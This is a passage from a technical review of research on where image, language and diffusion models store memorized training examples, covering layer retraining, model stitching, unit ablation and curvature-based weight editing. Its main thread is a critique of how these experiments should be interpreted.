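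A failed test is much harder to interpret. Many settings of a layer's weights can fit the correctly labeled images, but only some of them pass on the small differences that set the mislabeled horse apart. If training arrives at a setting that doesn't, the network no longer gives the horse its wrong label, even though the frozen layers still contain the information required to do so. The test can show that a layer is redundant, but not that it is necessary.

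While layer 5 of the ResNet-9 trained on MNIST was being retrained, the network at one stage gave over 70% of the mislabeled images their wrong labels, but by the end it did so for fewer than 10%. The peak shows that the other layers held most of the information, though the final figure alone would suggest the opposite. Maini and colleagues describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorizing mislabeled images, but by their own reasoning this experiment cannot establish that.

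They also repeated the retraining without any wrong labels, using consistency scores below 0.5 to pick out atypical images. This time no single layer appeared to be needed, because the network could still classify the atypical images correctly after any one layer had been retrained on typical images alone. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that, when only the last layer is retrained, very few examples have to be in the training data to be classified correctly.

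Maini and colleagues conclude that memorization of atypical examples is even more dispersed than memorization of mislabeled ones. Another explanation is that atypical examples pass the test more easily. An unusual photograph of a bird still shares features with other birds, so a layer trained on ordinary birds can help classify it. But training on clean examples makes a network less likely to give a mislabeled image its assigned label, because it strengthens the link between the image's visible features and its true class.

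Even for mislabeled images, the results do not show that all layers are equally involved. Maini and colleagues retrained only one layer or group of layers at a time, so they could not detect information duplicated across two layers.

### How far the results conflict

The two studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly.

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
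|---|---|---|
| Share of labels changed | 50% in the main results | 10%, with checks at 5% and 20% |
| Training length | Up to 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Data for rewinding | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Main outcome | Test accuracy regained | Wrong labels kept on training images |

A network can regain accuracy on new images and still give many memorized images their wrong labels. Suppose that memorizing a horse image mislabeled as a truck has moved it far into the truck region and moved some new horse images just across the boundary. Rewinding a layer might shift all of these images back a little, enough to correct the new ones and restore test accuracy but not enough to correct the memorized one. This is plausible because Ketha and Ramaswamy showed that networks that have memorized wrong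 labels still contain information that would allow much better predictions for new images.

The amount of memorization may also matter. Half of CIFAR-100 is 25,000 images, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000. Stephenson and colleagues saw much the same class geometry across a wide range of noise levels, so the noise level alone probably doesn't explain why their late layers changed. Neither study tested the effect of training length, but a network trained for 20 times as many epochs could come to rely more on its late layers.

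Architecture can explain only part of the difference. VGG networks and ResNets have different critical layers even when all the labels are correct, but both studies included ResNets. Rewinding either of the last two layers of ResNet-18 affected test accuracy, whereas rewinding the final layers of ResNet-9 and ResNet-50 barely affected the memorized labels. To test the two accounts against each other, one could retrain the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 on clean images after 1,000 epochs and then count the wrong labels.

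For now, the retraining results are strong evidence against the idea that only the last layers memorize, at least in a ResNet-9 with a moderate share of wrong labels. The earlier layers of that network held enough information to bring the wrong labels back. In VGG-16, undoing the training of one late layer can still reverse most of the loss in accuracy on new images that memorization causes. That may be enough for someone who wants a more accurate classifier, but not if the memorized examples have to be removed.

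### Replacing layers with those of another network

Rewinding can only restore weights that the network once had. Model stitching instead combines the early layers of one network with the late layers of another. Two separately trained networks may represent the same features in different channels, so the experimenter adds a small layer between the two parts and trains only that layer. In a convolutional network, this stitching layer mixes the channels at each image position separately.

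*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, trained from different random weights, could be stitched together at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. Results were similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. A large loss after stitching is therefore a sign that two networks differ by more than their random starting weights.

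In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) compared networks trained on partly wrong labels with networks trained on correct ones. They used a custom convolutional network and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Removing the effects of label noise from the early layers sharply reduced memorization and improved accuracy on new images. It also made the deeper layers behave more like those of the network trained on correct labels. When they cleaned the layers up to a certain depth, the network generalized about as well as one trained without any wrong labels.

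In the reverse combination, however, with noisy early layers and clean deep layers, the network could not memorize perfectly. Gupta, Saha and Rai take this as evidence that the deeper layers play the dominant role in memorization.

The results do not require a conclusion that strong. If cleaning the early layers removes most of the memorization, the deep layers cannot produce the wrong labels without them. The early layers are not sufficient on their own either, if clean deep layers prevent perfect memorization. The simplest explanation is that early layers preserve or amplify details that distinguish individual images, and deep layers connect those details to labels. Changing either set of layers could then break the connection, and the size of the effect would not show how much information those layers hold.

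### Wrong labels in language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether the same pattern holds for text. They fine-tuned (trained further) four pretrained 12-layer language models, BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, on each of 12 classification tasks. Five tasks tested general language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The others covered sentiment, hate speech and topics. In each task, 15% of the training examples had wrong labels.

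The researchers used four methods to find the layers involved:

- Retraining resets a group of layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and trains them on correctly labeled examples only.
- Swapping replaces layers with those of a twin model fine-tuned on the original labels.
- The gradient method measures which layers would have to change most to forget the wrong labels.
- Probes test how well each layer's activations distinguish mislabeled examples from the rest.

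Swapping layers between the twin models needs no stitching layer because both start from the same language model and see the examples in the same order. Combining their layers caused an average error of only 0.3% on correctly labeled examples, so the layers evidently still worked together.

Dankers and Titov first tested these methods on models where they knew which layers had memorized the wrong labels. They let the task with wrong labels change only two chosen layers, while a different task trained the whole model. Retraining and swapping found the chosen layers almost every time. The gradient method and the probes ranked one of the chosen layers first in just over 60% of cases, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The near-perfect scores somewhat overstate how well retraining and swapping work, because restricting memorization to whole layers suits methods that reset or replace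 whole layers.

In the main experiments, where the wrong labels could affect every layer, changing a single layer did little. For most combinations of model and task, changing even the most influential layer removed fewer than 15% of the wrong labels, relative to changing the whole model. For the two tasks the researchers studied more closely in OPT-125m, sentence inference and movie-review sentiment, they had to change 7 to 10 consecutive layers out of 12 to undo the memorization completely.

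The early layers generally mattered more than the late ones, especially in the language-understanding tasks. Replacing the bottom six layers kept mislabeled examples from moving to their wrong class in every task, but replacing the top six did so in only a few. The ranking of tasks by how much they depended on early layers was largely consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 for the retraining results. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the middle layers mattered most, although the order of the tasks was similar.

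To see why changing early layers worked better, Dankers and Titov drew a line at each layer between the average activations of the true class and those of the wrong class, and measured where the mislabeled examples fell on it. The examples moved gradually toward the wrong class over many layers. In the sentence-inference task, they were already closer to the wrong class after a few layers, so clean top layers could not move them back. In topic classification, this happened in later layers.

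The better a model generalized to new examples, the more its later layers took part in memorizing the wrong labels. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation between memorization depth and accuracy on new data was between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers measured depth. This could help explain why image studies have more often located memorization in late layers, although no experiment compared images and text under the same conditions. Most of the tasks with late memorization had more than two classes, but reducing them to two made little difference to the depth.

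The probes pointed to deeper layers than retraining and swapping did. A probe shows where mislabeled examples become easy to tell apart, whereas swapping can disrupt the processing that leads up to that point. All of these results describe groups of mislabeled examples, so a single example could still depend mainly on one or two layers, which could differ between examples. The weak effect of changing any one layer makes it unlikely that the examples share a common location.

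*Reason to Rote* (2025) offers a possible reason the layers are so hard to separate. It trained language models on reasoning tasks with a small number of wrong labels. The models still computed the correct answers internally after memorizing the wrong ones, and memorization relied on the same mechanisms as ordinary reasoning. If the wrong label is a late adjustment to a correct calculation, damaging the layers that perform the calculation will also disturb the memorized label, even if those layers store nothing about that example.

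### Word-for-word recall in language models

A language model can also memorize long passages of its training text. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) studied this in two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. For each family, they collected 15,000 passages that the models could usually complete word for word. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens and had to reproduce the next 50, while the Pythia models received 32 and had to reproduce the next 32.

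Each block of a transformer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The researchers bypassed attention in one block at a time by making every token attend only to itself:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; I\,V$$

Q, K and V are matrices computed from the tokens, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The expression on the left averages the rows of V, weighted by how well the tokens match. The identity matrix I on the right gives each token only its own row of V. Setting the attention output to zero would have been simpler, but it distorted the activations so much that the models produced gibberish.

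Bypassing attention in many of the late blocks (mainly blocks 18 to 24 in GPT-Neo-1.3B) greatly reduced exact recall with little loss on tests of reasoning and language understanding. Bypassing it in early blocks also removed nearly all recall, but test accuracy fell to chance and the models no longer wrote coherent text. Bypassing a single late block helped less in larger models.

In a follow-up experiment, Menta and colleagues divided each model into four equal groups of blocks and bypassed all the attention in one group at a time. Exact recall fell to almost zero whichever group they bypassed, but the model kept more of its other abilities when they bypassed the last group. The experiment shows where recall can be disrupted with the least damage to other abilities, which is useful in practice, but it does not show that the memorized text is stored there. The results therefore cast doubt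 on their conclusion that attention in the deeper blocks is mainly responsible for memorization.

The mathematical argument in the paper has the same limitation. It gives an upper limit on how much a change in one block can grow in the next:

$$\lVert D_{L+1}\rVert \le (1+\lVert W_{L+1}\rVert)(1+\alpha_{L+1})\lVert D_L\rVert$$

D_L is the change in the last token's activations after block L. W is a linear approximation of the next block's feed-forward step, and the formula leaves out the approximation error. α is the last token's attention weight on itself in that block. If W has a norm of 0.5 and α is 0.2, for example, the limit grows by a factor of 1.8 per block, or nearly 360 over ten blocks. This suggests why early changes can do more damage, but the limit applies to every prediction, memorized or not.

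Exact recall is also a fragile measure. A model that produced each of 50 tokens correctly with a probability of 98% would complete only about 36% of the passages without a mistake, if errors were independent. Menta and colleagues therefore also counted matching tokens, and this count fell too when they bypassed late blocks. But they always took the model's most probable next token, so other prompts or sampling methods might still have recovered the text. They also left the feed-forward steps intact, and much of the research on stored facts that Dankers and Titov review places factual knowledge in those steps.

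## Removing single units

Resetting a layer changes all of its units, so it can fail to show that an example depends on only a few of them. Researchers have therefore also switched off units one at a time or in small groups and checked which predictions changed. In image classifiers, switching off a handful of units often removes a memorized label with little damage to other predictions. In networks trained on arithmetic, memorized answers have been harder to separate from the general rule.

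### Searching for the units behind one prediction

Maini and colleagues used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never reverses it. The search starts from a trained network and one training image. It scores every unit, switches off the highest-scoring one by setting its output to zero, and repeats. It stops when the network no longer gives the image its training label, and the result is the number of units switched off.

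At each step, the search picks layer l and unit j by

$$(l^*,j^*)=\arg\max_{l,j}\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(\ell\big(\overline{F}(x_i),y_i\big)-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}\big(S,\overline{F}\big)\right)\right]_j$$

Here θ_l is the weights of layer l, and the first loss is for the chosen image x_i with its training label y_i. The second is the average loss on the training set, estimated from a random batch. Subtracting it protects other examples, because a unit scores highly only if it matters much more to the chosen image than to the rest. Suppose one unit has gradients of 3.0 and 2.8, and another has 1.2 and 0.1. The search picks the second unit, which scores 1.1 against the first's 0.2, although the first has more influence on the chosen image.

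The bar over F means the network's output is averaged over five copies of the input, each with different random noise. A tiny, carefully chosen disturbance often changes a network's output, and a search guided by gradients could exploit this weakness without finding the units that matter. Averaging over noisy copies makes that less likely.

Maini and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, using a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Over about 30 training runs, they had to switch off an average of 5.1 units to change the prediction for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, switching off fewer than 10 units was enough. Accuracy on the remaining training images was about 10% higher after switching off the units for a mislabeled image than after switching off those for a correctly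 labeled one.

The units were scattered over several layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of image. This fits the retraining experiments on the same type of network, in which most single layers were redundant for the wrong labels.

The unit count can also help find wrong labels in a dataset. A common measure of such a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random mislabeled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one. The unit count reached 0.89, compared with 0.87 for learning time and 0.93 for forgetting time. Learning time scored much lower in the earlier study that introduced forgetting time, so small gaps between these methods probably mean little.

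A low count does not prove that five units store the label. Mislabeled images tend to lie close to the decision boundary, and the features they share with their true class push the prediction back toward that class. A small disturbance may therefore be enough to change the answer, even if the information is spread over hundreds of units. Protecting other examples also widens the gap between the two averages. The units that recognize a correctly labeled horse are also important for thousands of other horses, so the search has to avoid them and remove many less important ones instead. The opposing gradients of the two groups suggest that undoing a wrong label conflicts much less with the other images.

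The search therefore measures how easily one prediction can be made wrong without changing others. This is useful for removal, but the units left on may still contain enough information to restore the label. Because the counts were low, Maini and colleagues tried reserving units for individual examples during training.

### Rare combinations of bird and background

Mislabeled images are artificial, but some correctly labeled images cause similar problems. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A network can classify most of these images correctly using a spurious correlation, in which the background matches the label in the training data but has nothing to do with its meaning. A network that relies on the background has to treat waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as exceptions.

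*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few units hold these exceptions. Its ResNet-50 correctly classified over 97% of the training images in each of the two majority groups, but only 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, the two minority groups. Accuracy on new images was 12 to 13 points lower than on training images for the minority groups and at most 1.4 points lower for the majority groups.

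The researchers ranked the units by the size of the gradient of a group's loss or by the size of the unit's weights, then switched off the top one, two or three. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in a minority group and by no more than about 2 in a majority group. Replacing the units' weights with small random values had similar effects. Adding weak noise to the existing weights usually had less effect. It changed minority accuracy by under one point for units chosen by gradient, but by up to 9 points for units chosen by weight size. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, switching off one unit changed training accuracy by 10 points in the minority group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points in the other three groups.

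If these units only memorize, switching them off should lower accuracy on training images but not on new ones. For waterbirds on land, switching off the three units with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 10.7 points and test accuracy by 0.3. But for landbirds on water, the same step changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2. The groups are also small. The training set contains 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six images.

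The network also already misclassified many minority images, so others were probably close to the decision boundary. Almost any damage to the network could then change minority accuracy more than majority accuracy. Switching off random units would have tested this, but You et al. compared only groups of images and did not compare the chosen units with random ones. The critical units were spread across several early layers, however, which agrees with the scattered pattern in the greedy search.

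You et al. also trained the network further to produce the same features as a copy of itself without the top 0.01% of its units. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64% to 81%. But the method also changed the loss function, and with the usual loss the gain was only 7 points, so the improvement is only indirect evidence about the units.

### Measuring memorization without labels

Counting changed predictions requires labels, and many image networks are trained without them. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabeled images to turn each picture into a list of features that other programs can use. One common method trains it to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) introduced two measures of memorization for such networks in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, LayerMem for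 layers and UnitMem for units.

LayerMem compares an encoder f that trained on certain images with an encoder g that did not:

$$\mathrm{LayerMem}(l)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_g^{\,l}(x_i)-d_f^{\,l}(x_i)}{d_g^{\,l}(x_i)+d_f^{\,l}(x_i)}$$

The distance d is the average difference between layer l's outputs for two altered versions of image x_i. If the distance is 0.6 in the encoder that trained on the image and 1.0 in the other, the image contributes 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. A score near 0 means training on the images made no difference. Because each layer works on the output of the previous one, Wang and colleagues also report the increase in score from layer to layer.

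In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the LayerMem score rose from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth, with each layer adding a similar amount (0.027 to 0.034). For the 50 most memorized of 100 images, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.82, and every layer again contributed. In a small vision transformer, the fully connected layers added more than the attention layers (0.022 versus 0.010 in the last block).

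Different layers also ranked the images differently. Layers 7 and 8 shared 94% of their 100 most memorized images, but layers 1 and 8 shared only 16%. An average over many images can therefore rise smoothly from layer to layer while the scores of individual images change in quite different ways. LayerMem has the same limitation as a probe, though, because a late layer may only amplify a difference that arose in an early one.

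UnitMem measures how strongly a unit responds to one training image compared with all the others:

$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

The first term, μ_max, is the unit's highest average activation for any one image, where each average is over altered versions of the same image. μ_rest is the unit's average activation over the remaining images. A unit with values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every image scores 0, and one that responds to only one image scores 1.

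Average UnitMem was higher in deeper layers, but every layer, including the first, contained some high-scoring units. The units with the highest scores tended to respond most to the images that the whole encoder had memorized most. In the later layers of networks trained with labels, by contrast, most units responded more selectively to a class than to any single image.

To check UnitMem, Wang and colleagues trained individual units further on one image, and the units' scores rose as expected. But a high score does not by itself show memorization, because UnitMem, unlike LayerMem, does not compare the network with one that never trained on the image. If only one picture in the dataset contains a bright purple object, a unit that detects purple will score highly even if it learned to detect purple elsewhere.

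High-scoring units are also poor candidates for removal, because removing them reduces general ability more than removing random units does. Wang and colleagues switched off 10% of the encoder's units and tested how well a simple classifier could use the remaining features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70% to 49% when they removed the highest-scoring units, to 57% for random units and to 63% for the lowest-scoring ones. They expected this result because they consider memorization necessary for good features. The result could equally mean that units with very selective responses detect useful features.

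### Rules and exceptions in arithmetic

Arithmetic has a clear line between a general rule and a memorized case, which natural images lack. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The modulus was 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with up to 80% of the answers wrong, and tested them on new pairs with correct answers.

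The networks had one layer of hidden units, whose contributions add up to the output. When such a network learns modular addition, its units develop wave-like weights that rise and fall at regular intervals across the numbers from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu used two scores to rank the units:

$$\mathrm{IPR}_m=\left(\frac{\lVert\tilde w_m\rVert_4}{\lVert\tilde w_m\rVert_2}\right)^{4},\qquad \mathrm{Str}_m=\lVert w_m\rVert_\infty\;\phi\big(\lVert u_m\rVert_\infty+\lVert v_m\rVert_\infty\big)$$

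For unit m, the vectors u and v contain the weights from the two input numbers, and w contains the weights to the 113 possible answers. The tilde marks the Fourier transform, which splits the weights into waves of different frequencies. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if only one frequency contributes and 1/50 if 50 frequencies contribute equally. The second score, called neuron strength, is roughly the largest contribution the unit could make to any answer. In the formula, φ is the unit's activation function and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value in a vector.

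Liu and Lu then split the units by working from both ends of the ranking. They added units one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept the set with the best accuracy on a separate group of correctly labeled pairs as the generalizing set. To get the memorizing set, they added units from the bottom until the set reproduced a chosen share of the wrong training labels.

The two sets shared no units in networks that were wide enough. The generalizing set was smaller when more labels were wrong. Both scores worked about equally well for addition and subtraction, but only neuron strength helped with modular multiplication, where the rule does not produce regular waves when the numbers are in their original order.

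Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar division in *To grok or not to grok* by switching units off in order of IPR. When they started with the lowest-IPR units, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily. Starting with the highest-IPR units lowered accuracy on new pairs and correctly labeled training pairs, but the network still gave the wrong labels it had learned.

However, sorting the units into sets does not fully isolate the rule. Keeping only the generalizing set improved accuracy on new pairs, mainly when few labels were wrong. Liu and Lu got much better results by keeping every unit but retaining only the strongest frequency in its weights. Even with 80% wrong labels, the filtered network answered new pairs almost perfectly. When they filtered the generalizing set and discarded the other units, accuracy stayed well below this level, so the discarded units must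 have contained part of the rule.

Many units in this network contribute to both the wrong labels and the rule, so a memorizing unit is one that contributes more to the wrong labels. The filter separates the two better because it can split a unit's weights, but it requires knowing what the solution looks like. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights of a transformer trained on the same task. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 37% and accuracy on new pairs rose from 77% to 88%, so the separation was again partial.

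*Reason to Rote* looks more closely at one unit that is used for both addition and memorization. It trained a four-layer transformer to add two four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers wrong in the main experiments. The model first learned to add correctly, even on the examples with wrong labels, and memorized those labels later. The researchers could therefore compare each unit's activation on the same sum before and after memorization.

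One wrong training example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the correct sum is 7564. The unit with the most influence on the memorized answer normally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It still responded this way after memorization, but its activation for this example had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in a whole upper layer, the model largely lost the memorized answers and still added correctly.

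Switching this unit off would have had nearly the opposite effect. Its activation for the memorized sum is already close to zero, so setting it to zero would barely affect the wrong answer but would remove a signal that the model uses for thousands of correct answers. A search that only sets units to zero can miss a unit that helps produce a memorized answer by having an activation near zero.

The evidence that memorized answers rely on the correct calculation comes from a second model, which answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" that require finding the mentor first. Removing information about the mentor from the model's activations made memorized wrong answers less likely, but harmed correct reasoning more. Switching off important attention heads (separate parts of an attention step) usually weakened memorized answers less than correct ones. The model therefore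 seems to assemble a memorized answer from several sources, so losing one does not erase it.

By contrast, *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports separable groups of neurons for memorization and generalization, which could be used to steer a model toward either behavior. Its tests of generalization covered only two kinds of task. Steering also shows only that a group of neurons can influence which behavior the model shows, and the unit in the addition model could do that while contributing to both.

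The order of learning may explain part of the disagreement. The transformer in *Reason to Rote* had learned to add before it memorized any exceptions, so small changes to existing units were enough. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels early and learned the general rule much later, which may have left more units mainly devoted to memorization. Their training data also contained far more wrong labels in the hardest cases, and their networks had no later layers that could use the rule's result to produce an exception. No experiment has varied these factors separately, and all of these arithmetic models were small.

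### Copied images in diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to different images. But for some prompts, Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly every time (verbatim memorization), and for others it repeats the same layout with small variations (template memorization).

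In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 memorized prompts to search for the units responsible for memorization. They measured memorization by how similar the first noise-removal step was across different starting noise. They searched only the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the image calculation, and within those layers only the part that passes on the prompt's content.

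Their search ran in the opposite direction from the greedy one, starting by switching off every unit whose activation for the prompt was at least five standard deviations from its average on ordinary prompts. If the first steps were still too similar, it lowered this threshold and also switched off each layer's most active units. Once the similarity had fallen to a normal level, it switched units back on, first by layer and then individually, and kept off only those needed to prevent the copying. This second stage reduced the median number of units switched off from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

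The number of units that had to be switched off varied widely between prompts. One was enough for 28 verbatim prompts, and two-thirds of the verbatim prompts needed five or fewer. About 30% of the template prompts also needed five or fewer, but roughly a third needed 50 or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that template memorization involves more units because the images vary more.

This experiment did include random units as a comparison. For verbatim prompts, the typical similarity between the generated and original images was 0.83, where 1 means identical. It fell to 0.09 with the chosen units switched off, but only to 0.80 with the same number of random units from the same layers switched off. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed even with 750 units off. These results are much stronger evidence of selective control than a drop in accuracy without such a comparison.

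Several images can depend on the same unit. Two units in the first of the searched layers accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A single unit is also unlikely to contain all the detail of a photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the units as triggers for copying that other parts of the model carry out.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) later found in *Finding Dori* that memorized images remained in the model after such removal and that other inputs could still bring them back, which supports the distinction between a trigger and the stored image. Different removal methods also selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. Removing a single unit can therefore stop one prompt from producing a memorized image while leaving the weights that reproduce it in place.

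## Removing low-sensitivity directions in the weights

Liu and Lu's filter could isolate a general rule only because they knew in advance what form its weights would take. The Fisher information lets researchers split up the weights without knowing what the network has learned. It ranks directions in weight space by how strongly the network's outputs depend on them, averaged over many examples. In several kinds of network, removing the lowest-ranked directions has weakened memorized predictions much more than other predictions.

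### Shared and private directions

A direction in weight space is a fixed recipe for changing all of a layer's weights together, such as raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. The Fisher information measures how strongly the network's output probabilities react to a small step in each direction. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculate it as

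$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}p(c\mid x_i)\,s_{ic}\,s_{ic}^{\top},\qquad s_{ic}=\nabla_\theta\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

Here n is the number of examples, p(c|x_i) is the probability the network assigns to class c for example x_i, and θ is the layer's weights. The vector s_ic lists how much a small increase in each weight would change the logarithm of that probability. The formula uses the network's own probabilities instead of the given labels, so it also works on unlabeled data.

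The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions u_1, u_2, .... The eigenvalue λ_j is the average sensitivity of the output along u_j. A small step of length ε along u_j changes the output probabilities by about λ_jε²/2 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

F is an average of n matrices, one per example, so contributions add up when many examples are sensitive to the same direction, but a single example's contribution is divided by n. In a training set of 50,000 images, a direction with a sensitivity of 1 for every image has an average sensitivity of 1, while a direction with a sensitivity of 100 for one memorized image and 0 for all the others has an average of 0.002. The loss on a single memorized example is usually very sensitive to small changes in the weights, but Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*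 points out that, averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorization have lower sensitivity than those many examples share.

A model with two weights shows how this can be used for removal. Suppose the weights are 5 and 3, so the output is 5x₁ + 3x₂. In 999 of 1,000 training examples both inputs are 1, and in one memorized example they are 1 and −1. Raising both weights equally (the shared direction) changes the output only for the 999 ordinary examples. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount (the private direction) changes it only for the memorized example. If sensitivity is the squared change in output for a step of length 1, averaged over the training examples, it is 1.998 in the shared direction and 0.002 in the private direction.

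To remove the private direction, the experimenter projects the weights onto the shared one. In general, projecting a layer's weights w onto the k most sensitive directions gives

$$w^{(k)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_j^{\top}w)\,u_j$$

With k = 1, the weights in the example change from 5 and 3 to 4 and 4. The output for ordinary examples stays at 8, and the output for the memorized example falls from 2 to 0. Setting either weight to zero would have changed every output.

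However, the Fisher information describes the effect of small steps, while a projection removes everything the weights contain along a direction, which can be a large change. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that small steps along one direction in a trained model barely affected its output. But removing that direction and one other from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, depending on the stage of training. Removing random pairs of directions had no effect. Low sensitivity alone therefore does not show that a direction is safe to remove.

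### Recited text in language models

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to OLMo-2, a family of open language models, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They use the term "curvature" because, with the usual training loss, the Fisher information also measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

The exact matrix is too large to compute for such models. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. The researchers used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds an approximation from two much smaller matrices:

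$$F_W\approx G\otimes A=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$$

Here a is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs, and E is an average over ordinary text. In the example, A has 16 million entries and G has 100 million. Each direction pairs one eigenvector of A with one of G, so it describes how much one pattern of inputs drives one pattern of outputs. Its sensitivity is the product of their eigenvalues. The approximation treats activations and gradients as unrelated, which is only roughly true.

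In the 7-billion-parameter model, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the weight matrices in the feed-forward steps of layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept the most sensitive directions, enough to account for 60% of the total sensitivity, and set the rest to zero. They tested the edited model on passages from its pretraining data and on 512 historical quotations. The unedited model could complete both kinds of text almost without fail. The table compares the result with two other edits. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

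| OLMo-2 7B | Passages recalled exactly | Quotations recalled exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that uses a list of memorized passages to search for individual weights to switch off. It worked on passages similar to those on the list but left most of the quotations intact, and it often made the model repeat a single word. The K-FAC edit removed far more of the text that was not on the list.

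The SVD (singular value decomposition) edit keeps the directions in which the weight matrix is largest, without measuring sensitivity. It did about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model, so this experiment is weak evidence that sensitivity in particular identifies memorized text. One possible reason is that weight matrices are largest along the most common input patterns, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this directly. K-FAC did better on the 1B model, where exact recall of the quotations fell to 28% with K-FAC and 40% with SVD, at similar perplexity.

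The edit needs no list of passages to remove, but the researchers used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold. The edited model still reproduced at least three-quarters of the required tokens for 24% of the quotations. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly recalled text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

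### Abilities kept and lost

The K-FAC edit also reduced some useful abilities. After the edit, the 7B model's scores were 66% to 74% of their original values on mathematics, 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. On a set of trivia questions, accuracy fell from 78% to 65% without a source text, but only from 76% to 72% with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, so the model could still find and use a fact in the prompt.

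Much of the drop in mathematics performance came from calculation errors. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Its score fell by a third on university-level mathematics questions but stayed the same on computer science questions.

These ranges cover selected tasks, and some results outside them were worse. Accuracy fell from 29% to 12% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62% to 40% on counting objects. The largest gain in logical reasoning, from 76% to 81% on true-or-false expressions, is about 12 questions out of 250 and could be due to chance.

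Arithmetic may suffer because the model has memorized many sums, or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. In either case, the directions involved would have low average sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic problems, like memorized text, activated the least sensitive directions relatively strongly, but this is compatible with both explanations.

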